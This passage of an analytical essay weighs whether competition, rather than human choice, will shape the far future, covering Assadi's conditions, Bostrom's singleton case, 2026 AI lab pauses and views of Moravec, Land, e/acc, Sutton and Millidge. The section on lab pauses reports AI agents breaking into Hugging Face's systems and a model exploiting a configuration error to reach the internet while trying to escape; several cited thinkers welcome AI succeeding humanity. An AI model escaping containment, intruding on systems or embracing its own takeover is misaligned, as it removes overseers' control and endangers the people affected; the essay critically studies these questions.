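Carlsmith's locusts do not exist yet, and he admits that he chose them because they are an especially hard case. Competition might never produce them, but agents could gradually become more like them as things they once wanted as means became ends in themselves. Christiano noticed something similar in human organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want it only as a means struggle to expand without compromising their values.

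Locust-like agents would do less damage if holding territory in space took far fewer resources than seizing it. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80% and concluded that leaving locust-like agents alone might lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Sandberg likewise assumes that settlers could keep what they had claimed. A civilisation able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy its resources if anyone attacked. He notes that this threat would deter only invaders who want the resources, not those who simply want the defenders gone.

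Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about kinds of war that have never happened. A defensive advantage would also protect locust-like agents if they reached empty galaxies first, and the Eudaimonians would find it just as hard to take those galaxies from them. The same reader pointed out that defending territory would not help if a small group could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread and destroy everything.

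### Other handicaps for good values

Carlsmith lists several other ways good values might be a disadvantage. Some could also apply to bad values, because an agent that wants to make paperclips might also have moral scruples or someone to protect. But strategy stealing would have to work against every rival that actually appeared, so a single rival without these handicaps could cause trouble.

An agent that won't lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one that will, but others are more willing to trade with an agent they can trust. This helps most when partners meet again and can find out who cheated, and very little if one successful betrayal would settle the contest for good.

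An agent with no rules against any particular act may still care about the harm its actions cause. If the fastest-growing economy relied on tyranny or suffering workers, the Eudaimonians could keep pace only by creating some of the misery they wanted to prevent, while paperclip makers wouldn't mind creating it. People often reply that free societies have outcompeted dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers about 100 years and a small sample of possible political systems.

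**Vulnerable dependants.** Shulman's probes can carry instructions to create happy people later, but people who are already alive need food, air and protection from disease throughout the race. Supporting them might take only a modest share of an agent's resources, such as 1% of its returns. The greater weakness is that an enemy could threaten them to coerce the agent, a tactic that wouldn't work against a rival that cared about nobody.

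An agent that doesn't care whether its successors' values drift can save the resources it would otherwise use to check them. Storing copies of a mind might take few resources, but supervising successors that had to keep learning would take more, and a careless rival could let its successors learn whatever helped them win.

**Unequal persuasion.** Some values may be easier to spread than others, and nobody knows whether this would favour good values or bad ones. An agent that refused to manipulate people would have fewer ways to persuade them, but people might also find kindness attractive.

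An agent that never stops to ask whether it is making a terrible mistake can act sooner, and it might win even if it would regret the result on reflection. In a race across the universe, this advantage could be tiny. By Sandberg's figures, a year's delay is worth accepting on a journey of a billion light-years if it increases speed by about one part in a billion. The Eudaimonians could think for a long time without falling behind if they learned anything useful about probes while thinking, and if nobody took the nearby resources in the meantime. A race to build advanced AI is much shorter. Leads at the top of the rankings typically last about seven weeks, so a company that stopped for a year to consider what it was doing might have several rivals ahead of it when it started again.

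## What could stop competition from deciding

The leading AI companies might all prefer a slower race, just as the families in the enhancement game might all vote for a ban. Such preferences affect the outcome only if somebody can change the terms of the contest. Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competitive pressure from deciding the future:

- A world government could forbid practices that win contests but have results people don't want.
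- Strong multilateral coordination could let states hold one another to an agreement without a government above them.
- A strong defensive advantage could let a community ignore its rivals, because they couldn't take what it had.

None of these guarantees that humanity will choose its future. A world government, for example, might never notice the problem. But Assadi sees no way for humanity to choose without at least one of the three.

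### World government

Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory. A world government would have that monopoly everywhere, including any settlements in space. It could ban an enhancement that each country would otherwise feel it had to allow. It could also give settlers legal title to particular stars and tax them, so that the people who sacrificed most for speed wouldn't end up owning everything.

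Countries might create such a government voluntarily by handing over powers a few at a time. The American states did something similar in the 1780s, when they replaced the weak Articles of Confederation with a stronger constitution. Today's international bodies have far less power than such a government would. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries use nuclear power and withholds its help from those it believes are building weapons, but it cannot use force against them.

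A world government could also come from conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% with the industrial revolution, and it acquired the largest empire in history. Assadi puts the United States and China at roughly 15% each today and imagines a new burst of growth taking one of them to 95%. Even that lead might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons, and its artillery within range of Seoul, make it very dangerous to attack. A conqueror might also need a way to block missiles. Several countries might also grow quickly at the same time.

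The main reason to doubt that a world government will end competition is that no state has ever ruled the whole world, though political units have grown from bands of foragers to empires and superpowers, and the trend may point towards a single government. Such a government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape humans for most of the time that the Earth will support life. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a world constitution could last for an extremely long time if the government had no outside rivals and its AI officials never changed their loyalties.

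### Cooperation without a government

Suppose 100 herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner £100 but does £150 of damage to the grass, a loss the herders share equally. The owner loses only £1.50, so he gains £98.50 overall. But if every herder adds a cow, each gains £100, loses £150 and is £50 worse off. The biologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968 and argued that only a state could prevent it, by regulating the pasture or by dividing it into private plots and enforcing the boundaries.

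Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics, showed that people often manage shared resources without the state. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting spots, and each fisher moved along one spot every day. Anyone who cheated would be fishing in somebody else's spot, and that person had good reason to notice and complain. Ostrom also studied farmers in Switzerland and Japan who had shared land for centuries without ruining it.

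Governments have sometimes cooperated without a world authority to compel them, as when they agreed to restrict the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. But Alanya's system relied on fishers who met often and could see from their boats when someone cheated. A laboratory could train a forbidden AI system in secret, and a clinic could secretly edit embryos. Ostrom's evidence shows that people can cooperate without a state, but it gives less support to the idea that rivals could agree to restrict activities that are so easy to hide.

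Assadi uses the work of James Fearon, a political scientist who studies war, to explain why states find it difficult to agree. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so they would do better to predict the result and divide the prize accordingly. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 units. A war would do 10 units of damage to each, and both know that the first country has a 60% chance of winning. On average, a war would leave the first with 50 and the second with 30, so both would do better with any division that gives the first between 50 and 70.

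Private information can prevent this bargain. If the first country thinks its chance of winning is 80%, it will refuse anything below 70. If the second thinks its own chance is 60%, it will refuse anything below 50. No split satisfies both, because 70 and 50 add up to more than the whole territory. Comparing military secrets would correct the mistake, but it might also make the countries easier to attack. The United States might like to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, but an inspector who could confirm this might also learn how to target them.

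Even countries that agree about the odds face a commitment problem. Neither can be sure that the other will keep its word, because no court can force a powerful state to honor an agreement the way it can force a company to honor a contract. Suppose the first country peacefully receives 60 units of territory, and the extra land raises its chance of winning a later war over the whole territory to 75%. It could then expect 65 units from a war, so it might demand more. The second country can foresee this and may fight now, while its odds are better.

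A pause in AI development would raise both problems. Each developer would need to know that its rivals had really stopped and trust that they wouldn't restart as soon as it fell behind.

Governments might one day verify each other's weapons with cryptographic methods, which can already prove some facts without revealing the data behind them. They could also use inspectors as widely trusted as the Red Cross, although Assadi says in the Hear This Idea interview that the nuclear inspectors don't have that kind of trust. To make their promises credible, governments could deposit large sums with a neutral body and lose the money if they broke the agreement. The United States and Iran used a similar method after the 1979 revolution, when a joint commission settled most of their citizens' claims from frozen Iranian assets.

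More speculatively, rivals could build machines to enforce a treaty, but they would have to trust the machines. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote software for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear weapons. The code had to seem sound to expert judges while secretly accepting fakes, and the winner managed it by changing how much data the program analysed. Many writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such tricks by reading one another's code and rewriting themselves to keep their promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because future systems may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

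A richer world could also be more peaceful, because rivals might have less to gain from fighting. Someone with $1,000 might risk their life for another $1,000, but a billionaire would gain little from a second billion and have much more to lose. This depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra wealth, which is a fact about present human psychology. Minds shaped by competition might always want more, and agents with locust-like values certainly would.

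### Defensive advantage

Farmers displaced foragers from most of the world's good land, but for a long time they couldn't reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, so the islanders could go on hunting and gathering. If future technology made every country as hard to invade as those islands once were, each could ban enhancements or limit the copying of minds without worrying about what its neighbours did.

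Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defenders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the distances between stars would help defenders. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi mentions an opposing argument that a small, fast projectile could devastate a planet and might come from any direction. He has no firm view on which side would have the advantage.

Safety from invasion would also leave two kinds of competition in place. If anyone who reached an empty star could keep it, the most obsessive settlers might still get most of the stars. Parents in a country that nobody could invade might still buy enhancements just to keep up with one another, though their government would be free to stop them.

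### The lower bound

Assadi turns his three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone puts these probabilities at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. Then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

and the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. Assadi doesn't offer estimates of his own, and these numbers are only an illustration. The result is a minimum because competition might decide even if one of the conditions held, for instance under a world government that never used its powers.

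The second and third probabilities have to take the earlier failures into account. A world too suspicious to form a government would probably also be bad at keeping treaties, so ignoring the connection would give a figure that is too low.

The bound also assumes that competition always produces an unchosen result once all three conditions are missing. If it does so only half the time, the 0.21 becomes 0.105. If competition also decides in a tenth of the cases where at least one condition holds, that adds 0.1 × 0.79, or 0.079. The total is about 0.18, below the supposed minimum.

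Assadi is open about this assumption and accepts it in the interview, but it seems too strong. Technology might keep changing which traits win, or the winning way of life might happen to be one people would have chosen. Extinction or an AI takeover could also come first. Assadi adjusts for this by multiplying by the chance that neither does, so a 20% risk would reduce 0.21 to about 0.17.

He uses the formula to argue that nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future unless they are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. That is fair, but moderate confidence in each condition can add up to high confidence that at least one will hold. Someone who gave each condition an 80% chance, even if the others had failed, would get a bound of only 0.8%.

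### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom sees two possible remedies if competition, left alone, would eliminate eudaemonic agents and the worthwhile lives they lead. People could prevent these agents' rivals from arising, or change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents succeed. He doesn't claim to know that competition would eliminate them.

Bostrom thinks prevention would fail, because even perfectly copied minds change as they learn, and some people would be keen to multiply from the start. A society could rule out such changes only by banning experiments, enhancement and social reorganisation, and he thinks a society frozen in this way would be undesirable in itself. He also sees no practical and ethical way to remove the people most eager to copy themselves from the population. He would still support laws against specific dangers, such as powerful AI systems with goals hostile to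 human values.

Governments could instead use taxes and subsidies to change which agents prosper. Suppose a mind that outsources most of its thinking earns 120 units a year, while one that thinks for itself earns 100, and both spend everything on making copies. If there are equal numbers of each, a government could tax each mind of the first kind 12 units and give the money to the second kind. The first kind would then have 108 units each and the second 112, so the minds that think for themselves would multiply faster. Bostrom prefers this to a ban because people could still outsource a task when doing so saved more than the tax.

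He rejects the complaint that this would prop up the weak, because laws and institutions always help determine who is strong. A talent for drafting contracts, for example, is worth little in a country whose courts don't enforce them. He also doesn't want to eliminate every other kind of agent. Unconscious robots that owned property might take a growing share of the world's resources and still leave eudaemonic agents with more resources than before.

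People who value a worthwhile life could simply pay for one, so it isn't obvious that the government needs to subsidise it. Bostrom gives three reasons why a market might fail to protect eudaemonic agents:

- Their property might not be safe from more productive rivals. Even if rivals respected it, they might be first to claim the parts of space that nobody owns.
- Their values might not last. If a few eudaemonic agents lost their values in each generation, at least as many other agents would have to acquire them. Bostrom suggests that people who altered themselves could give a trusted copy the power to reverse the change.
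- Their survival might be a public good. Suppose a million people each value it at £100, and a fund of £10 million would secure it. A payment of £10 each would be a bargain, but nobody's £10 makes a noticeable difference, so everyone has a reason to let the others pay.

A single country could try to correct these failures, but Bostrom argues that selection would then reappear among countries. Those that taxed their most productive minds would grow more slowly than those that didn't, and would eventually have to drop the policy or lose their influence. This could happen quickly if minds could copy themselves in days. A government that expected this might abandon the tax before any rival overtook it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution in the long run.

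Bostrom considers one other way for eudaemonic agents to survive. In a war over resources, they would probably not all fight on the same side, and some might ally with ruthless but powerful agents. Today such allies could betray them after the victory, but advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove it by letting others inspect their motives. Any eudaemonic agents on the winning side would then be safe for good. However, the war would be wasteful and might kill everyone, and the winning alliance would amount to a singleton, which Bostrom would prefer to create without a war.

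Bostrom's conclusion is less drastic than it may sound, because his definition of a singleton would include a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that people reliably enforced. Much of what Assadi calls strong coordination would therefore qualify. They differ more over defensive advantage, which plays little part in Bostrom's argument. A country that nobody could invade could tax its most productive minds indefinitely. Its share of the universe would shrink, which Bostrom would consider a great loss, but its people could keep living as they chose.

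How fast a lone country fell behind would also depend on how much its policy cost. By the earlier arithmetic, an investor who spends 1% of a 5% return takes about 1,390 years to fall to half of a rival's wealth. Protections that cost little could therefore survive for a very long time without a singleton.

### The danger of a permanent regime

Bostrom concedes that creating a singleton could make a permanent, global oppressive regime more likely. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that such a regime might last because its subjects would have no better country to compare it with, and its rulers wouldn't need foreign inventions to keep up with anyone. The rulers could let science and the economy stagnate, which might even make them safer, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous. Hanson fears that a world government would also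 decay, as old firms and legal systems seem to when nothing replaces them.

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that loyal AI systems could take over those jobs. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would help countries check that others were keeping a treaty, but would also help a ruler find dissenters. If nobody could break a commitment, it might remain in force even after everyone wanted to end it.

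Giving one government the power to stop competition everywhere is therefore a very dangerous remedy. Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising, and this seems right. An agreement limited to one technology would leave several centres of power in place, and its members could abandon it if it turned out to be a mistake. But the agreement would also be weaker because members could leave just to get ahead.

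Assadi also doubts that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future would achieve much. If competition is strong enough to override what people choose, it may also override their choice to stop it. But modern governments, unlike early farmers, have some means of coordinating across a continent, as the agreement on the ozone layer shows.

### Restraint over genome editing

The rules on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA that children pass on, show that countries can hold back without a world government. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids heritable changes, but it binds only the countries that have ratified it, which don't include the United States or China. Yet most of the 70 or so countries that don't permit edited babies reached that position without anyone forcing them. Assadi notices the same pattern in laws on human cloning.

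Countries now give up little by banning gene editing of children, because it can't yet make them cleverer. The bans would be harder to keep if one country allowed editing and the edited children clearly did better at school and work.

### Racing and restraint among AI developers

AI is a harder test because the leading companies already have a lot of money at stake. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Competition clearly overrode a stated value here. Anthropic could reply that pausing alone would only let less careful companies take the lead, which applies Bostrom's argument about local powers on a smaller scale.

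Later in the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. This came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it suspected that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security brought significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI's new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. That month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

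OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. By then OpenAI had barred internet access and fixed flaws that its own agents had found while trying to escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

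These pauses show restraint, since the companies gave up time and money. But a company whose systems break into other people's computers has commercial and legal reasons to stop, even if it cares only about winning. OpenAI's two training pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, were also much shorter than the roughly seven weeks a model typically stays at the top of the rankings, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would stop for long enough to lose its place.

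In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the race by putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself to accepting evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators could reduce the problem of private information if companies trusted the evaluators' reports about rivals. Coordinating the pace of progress would do more to slow the race, but it requires the companies to act together.

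The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, has similar limits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. The companies promised to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also notes that the accord doesn't appear to cover the wider industry.

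At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they do, outsiders will be more likely to discover whether a company is careless. But the accord sets no penalty for carelessness, and none of its four promises limits how fast a company may go.

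A stronger agreement among companies could also meet resistance from officials who want them to compete. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. He might see a joint slowdown by the market leaders the same way. That suspicion would be reasonable, since firms can have selfish reasons for agreeing to hold back a product.

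An American agreement would still leave out China. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, from Axios, reports that after a summit in September, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Talks could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and might eventually lead to inspections, but they do not limit what either country may build. If the leading Chinese models are only four to seven months behind the best American ones, as Britain's AI Security Institute found on cybersecurity tasks, the United States could lose its lead by pausing for a year unless China paused too.

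## Whether a future nobody chose would be bad

A person can believe that competition will decide what humans become and still think this would be terrible, just as we can be certain that everyone will die without thinking that death is good. Bostrom worries that more efficient minds might replace everyone who lives a worthwhile life. Other writers expect much the same thing and look forward to it. Bostrom and these writers disagree about what is valuable, and no forecast can settle that.

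### Machine children

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar future twelve years before Bostrom. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines uploaded people who have to earn their computer memory in a free market, alongside programs that never had bodies. An uploaded person would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane. Moravec estimates that these take about 1,000 times as much memory as the mind itself, so the person would pay about 1,000 times as much rent as a bodiless mind of the same size. He compares such a person to someone in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, people would give up the simulated body, then replace their own ways of thinking with programs bought from the AIs, until nothing about them was human.

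Moravec welcomed this. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, he told Charles Platt that robots would learn what they knew from people and so keep many of our priorities. He called them "a continuation of us", and said they would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct. He also thought human life had become repetitive, and asked whether anyone really wanted thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera".

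The comparison with children is weak. Parents don't expect their children to kill them, but Moravec doubted that humanity would last long once machines in space had a use for the Earth. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". His accounts of uploaded people and robots also conflict. If competition would strip an uploaded person of everything human, it would presumably also strip robots of the human priorities they started with. In the interview, the danger begins when a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research robots unsupervised in space, where they compete and evolve by themselves. Nothing in that process would favour robots that resembled their makers.

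### Capital and thermodynamics

The British philosopher Nick Land has, since the 1990s, treated capitalism as already working like an intelligence. In his view, it discovers what is profitable, reinvests the proceeds and builds better machines for doing both. He sees humans as only its temporary means, and he doesn't think of our successors as our children. Land also rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. He argues that a mind that used its intelligence to become more intelligent would outcompete any mind that used it for something else, until the only goal left was intelligence itself.

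Land's claim is about which minds would win, while Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so both could be true. Land's claim also faces the strategy-stealing argument, which is that a mind that wanted paperclips could spend a million years becoming more intelligent and make the paperclips afterwards. Land therefore needs to explain why wanting intelligence for its own sake would give a mind an advantage. Carlsmith doubts Land's conclusions but is interested in the idea that knowledge or intelligence might be valuable in itself. Many scholars would agree about knowledge, though most of them imagine that someone is there to enjoy it.

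Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI and markets to develop as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as Beff Jezos. He credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but bases his own case on physics. He argues that matter which captures usable energy and turns it into waste heat is exponentially more likely to arise than matter which doesn't. Living things do this, and do more of it as they multiply. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy, and companies and markets organise intelligent beings to find still more. He concludes that we should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and cleverer civilisations, biological or not. He also thinks we needn't fear "zombie" successors without consciousness, because conscious minds would outcompete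 them.

The physics he cites is real but supports much less than this. One of its central results, due to the chemist Gavin Crooks, compares a process with its own reverse:

P(forward) ÷ P(reverse) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy, roughly the disorder, that the process produces, in suitable units. A burning log produces an enormous amount, so we never see smoke and ash turn back into a log. But the formula doesn't compare burning with staying put, so we can't use it to predict whether a log in a shed will catch fire, or whether a fast-growing civilisation is more likely than a cautious one. The physicist Jeremy England, whom Beff also cites, has extended such results to compare different outcomes, but those comparisons also depend on how easily matter can reach each outcome.

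Even if the universe did favour rapid growth, we would need a separate reason to help it. A reader of Beff's notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil.

Beff's argument about variety is better. He cites a theorem by the biologist R. A. Fisher that average fitness rises faster when members of a population differ more in fitness. He objects to central control because it suppresses these differences. Suppose firms that make up half of an economy grow by 10% a year and the rest don't grow. Average growth is 5% in the first year and about 5.24% in the second, because the growing firms have become a larger share of the economy. If every firm grew by 5%, the average would stay at 5%. But selection also reduces variety. Once the faster firms make up nearly the whole economy, improvement stops until something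 new appears. Anyone who values variety for this reason should want to prevent one kind of competitor from winning completely.

### Succession and the Omega Point

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Richard Sutton* that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He argued that no government or organisation can impose a single plan on the world, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

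Sutton wants people to be proud of this, and ranks it with the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He thinks we can choose to see them as our offspring or as strangers. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

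Patel accepted all four steps but did not share the pride. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, so kinship with our successors would be little comfort. He added that a Russian who wanted change under the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind before supporting a revolution. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor, that most people have never had much influence on events, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist on the future going one's own way. Patel answered that parents can teach a child honesty without planning the child's career, and that people could treat AI similarly.

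Patel has the stronger argument here. If it is aggressive to impose a future on others, it is also aggressive to build a superintelligence that changes everyone's future without their agreement. Sutton says he wants change to be voluntary, but people who object to an inevitable succession can't decline it. He also conceded in the interview that succession could turn out badly, although NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good". In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and says we should therefore embrace it with courage and pride. If AI is inevitable, that might be a reason to prepare for it, but it isn't a reason to be proud of it.

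The hope that evolution is heading somewhere good also has an older, religious form. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, thought that matter tends to become more complex and that consciousness grows with complexity. He believed that human minds were joining into a layer of thought around the Earth, and that love would eventually unite them with one another and with God at what he called the Omega Point. Carlsmith presents this as the extreme version of the view that power and goodness go together. According to Carlsmith, Teilhard thought an asteroid couldn't wipe us out, because God wants us to reach the Omega Point.

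Teilhard at least explains why the winners would be good, since a good God would be directing the contest. This explanation is only as strong as the case for such a God. Moravec and the accelerationists share Teilhard's confidence in evolution but don't base it on God, so they need another reason to expect evolution to lead somewhere good.

### Whether past progress is a guide

The obvious reason to expect a future nobody chose to go well is the record so far. Evolution began with single cells and produced creatures that can think, love and write. In the past few centuries, people have also become much richer and lived much longer. Bostrom uses "Panglossian", after the foolish optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, for the view that this record gives us good reason to trust evolution in future.

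He replies that we may have been lucky. Suppose life began on a million planets and died out early on 99.9% of them. Intelligent beings would then appear on at most 1,000 planets, and all of them would look back on a long record of progress. If life had succeeded on all million planets, observers would see the same kind of record. We therefore can't tell from our own record which of these is true.

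Bostrom's argument removes a reason for optimism but doesn't give a reason for pessimism. He accepts that a closer study of evolution's history might show which steps were lucky. His argument also works better for the distant past than for recent centuries. If life had died out before evolving past slime, nobody would exist to observe it, but people could still exist if child mortality had never fallen. Modern progress is therefore some evidence about modern societies. However, it comes from a few unusual centuries in which the economy grew faster than the population, and that could stop being true if minds can be copied.

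The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life could have become more complex even if selection didn't favour complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it could only become more complex. If a lineage's complexity goes up or down by one step at random but can never fall below zero, the average lineage is at about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. Bacteria have stayed simple for billions of years and are still very successful.

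Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, accepts much of this but thinks selection has driven a different trend, towards cooperation on an ever larger scale. Molecules combined into cells, cells into animals, and bands of people into tribes, kingdoms and nations. Cheats usually undermine cooperation because they take its benefits without contributing. Stewart argues that larger units succeeded when something within them could reward contributors and suppress cheats, as governments do.

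If Stewart is right, the past was not just luck. But he thinks the trend will go further on Earth only if people deliberately continue it. Large cooperative units can also harm their members. A healthy body kills cells it no longer needs, much as Shulman's superorganisms would delete tired workers.

### Whether winners deserve to win

Competition produced much of what we value in ourselves, including affection, curiosity and a sense of fairness, which helped our ancestors survive. We can still distrust this process, because selection can remove what it once produced. Some fish that moved into dark caves, for example, lost their eyes. And although parental love is a product of selection, parents who lost their children would not be consoled to learn that something else had spread more successfully.

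Few people would openly argue that whatever wins deserves to win, but Bostrom suspects that some still believe it and think of it as respect for the natural order. He uses his example of the plague that kills every mammal to expose this belief. Moravec could answer that germs are stupid and our successors would be brilliant. That difference is important, but it means he values our successors for their intelligence rather than for winning. He would then have to show that competition will keep favouring what makes intelligence worth having.

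### What competition might preserve

The AI researcher Beren Millidge took a more moderate view in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, arguing that competition would leave much of what we value intact, though it isn't good in itself. He contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system takes over and everything depends on its goals, with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of systems compete. He doubts that such competition would turn every AI into the same ruthless maximiser, as pessimists expect. He points out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced all the others. An organism that puts energy into one ability has less for the rest, and when one type becomes common, others do well by specialising against it.

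Millidge thinks something similar happened with values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, but they have to deal with cheats. Affection holds allies together, and anger makes people punish rule-breakers. Many other animals seem to have versions of both. People also teach their children simple rules against stealing and killing, because nobody can work out in each case whether a crime would benefit them. AI systems that faced the same problems might develop similar values.

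He thinks this would happen only if the competitors had roughly equal power, could gain from trade, communicated well, and remembered who had cheated. They would also have to need protection against cheating and be unable to work out the best move in every situation.

The earlier game between two families shows why memory and equal power are so important. A family gains 3 by buying an enhancement when the other doesn't, and each family loses 2 when both buy. Suppose they play repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *δ* that they will play again. Each family holds back until the other buys, and from then on always buys. A family that breaks the truce gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round, so holding back is at least as good when

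3 ≤ 2*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.6. But if one family can't afford to retaliate, the other gains 3 in every round, and no value of *δ* protects the weaker family.

Humans might be in the weaker family's position. In the comments on Millidge's talk, one reader noted that people of similar power have learned to cooperate but have treated other animals very differently. Another compared a society of AI systems to a society of only corporations, which can keep agreements and build reputations even though nobody cares about them for their own sake. Millidge largely agreed, saying that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so reliably, and that AI systems might cooperate widely with each other but not with humans.

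A further objection was that cooperating out of self-interest isn't friendship. A child who always asks her parents for lifts will stop once she can drive, and a strategic AI could likewise drop an ally it no longer needed. Human affection often lasts after it has stopped being useful, and we value it partly for that. Millidge had anticipated some of this. He suggested that AI systems with enough computing power might calculate whether to cooperate each time, and would then have no values in the ordinary sense. If they could also read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible and much of our morality would have no purpose, which he thinks might be an improvement.

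Millidge also suggests that AI systems could merge into "super-minds", perhaps until only one was left. He is fairly hopeful about that last mind's values, because it would have to offer something attractive to each mind that joined. But one commenter pointed out that the terms would depend on bargaining power. A mind that wanted staples and had 1% of the power might join one that wanted paperclips, and the merged mind would care 1% about staples. People with little power could expect similar terms.

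Carlsmith considers a harsher world, in which selection constantly favours locust-like agents. He thinks they would be highly intelligent and might be conscious, but is less confident that they would feel pleasure. Some people hope that beauty would survive because efficient things, such as gazelles, are beautiful, but Carlsmith sees little beauty in missiles or factories. Cooperation would help powerful agents deal with one another, but it wouldn't give them any reason to be kind to the weak.

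Variety seems more likely to last. Competitors that kept adapting to one another might form something like an ecosystem rather than a monotonous galaxy of paperclips. Carlsmith also notes that competitiveness has no single scale, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land. This supports Millidge's point about plankton, though a varied world could still be cruel. Carlsmith suggests that we might feel about such a world as we do about nature, which some people love and others find full of suffering. He thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, so we shouldn't just let it happen.

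### Value erosion

Allan Dafoe uses the term *value erosion* for futures in which competition permanently removes much of their potential value, even if it doesn't destroy everything. A company in a race may cut back on safety or give up anything else that slows it down. Dafoe's present-day examples of what may be given up include privacy and relative equality. Each loss can be too small to look like a catastrophe. If each of 20 rounds of competition removed 5% of the remaining value, only about 36% of the original would be left.

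A future could therefore be much better than the present and still be a great loss. Suppose the present world has a value of 1, a competitive future 1,000, and the best future people could have achieved 100,000. People in the competitive future might be grateful to live there, but 99% of the possible value would be lost. This is why Bostrom would regret even a future in which eudaemonic agents survived with a shrinking share of resources.

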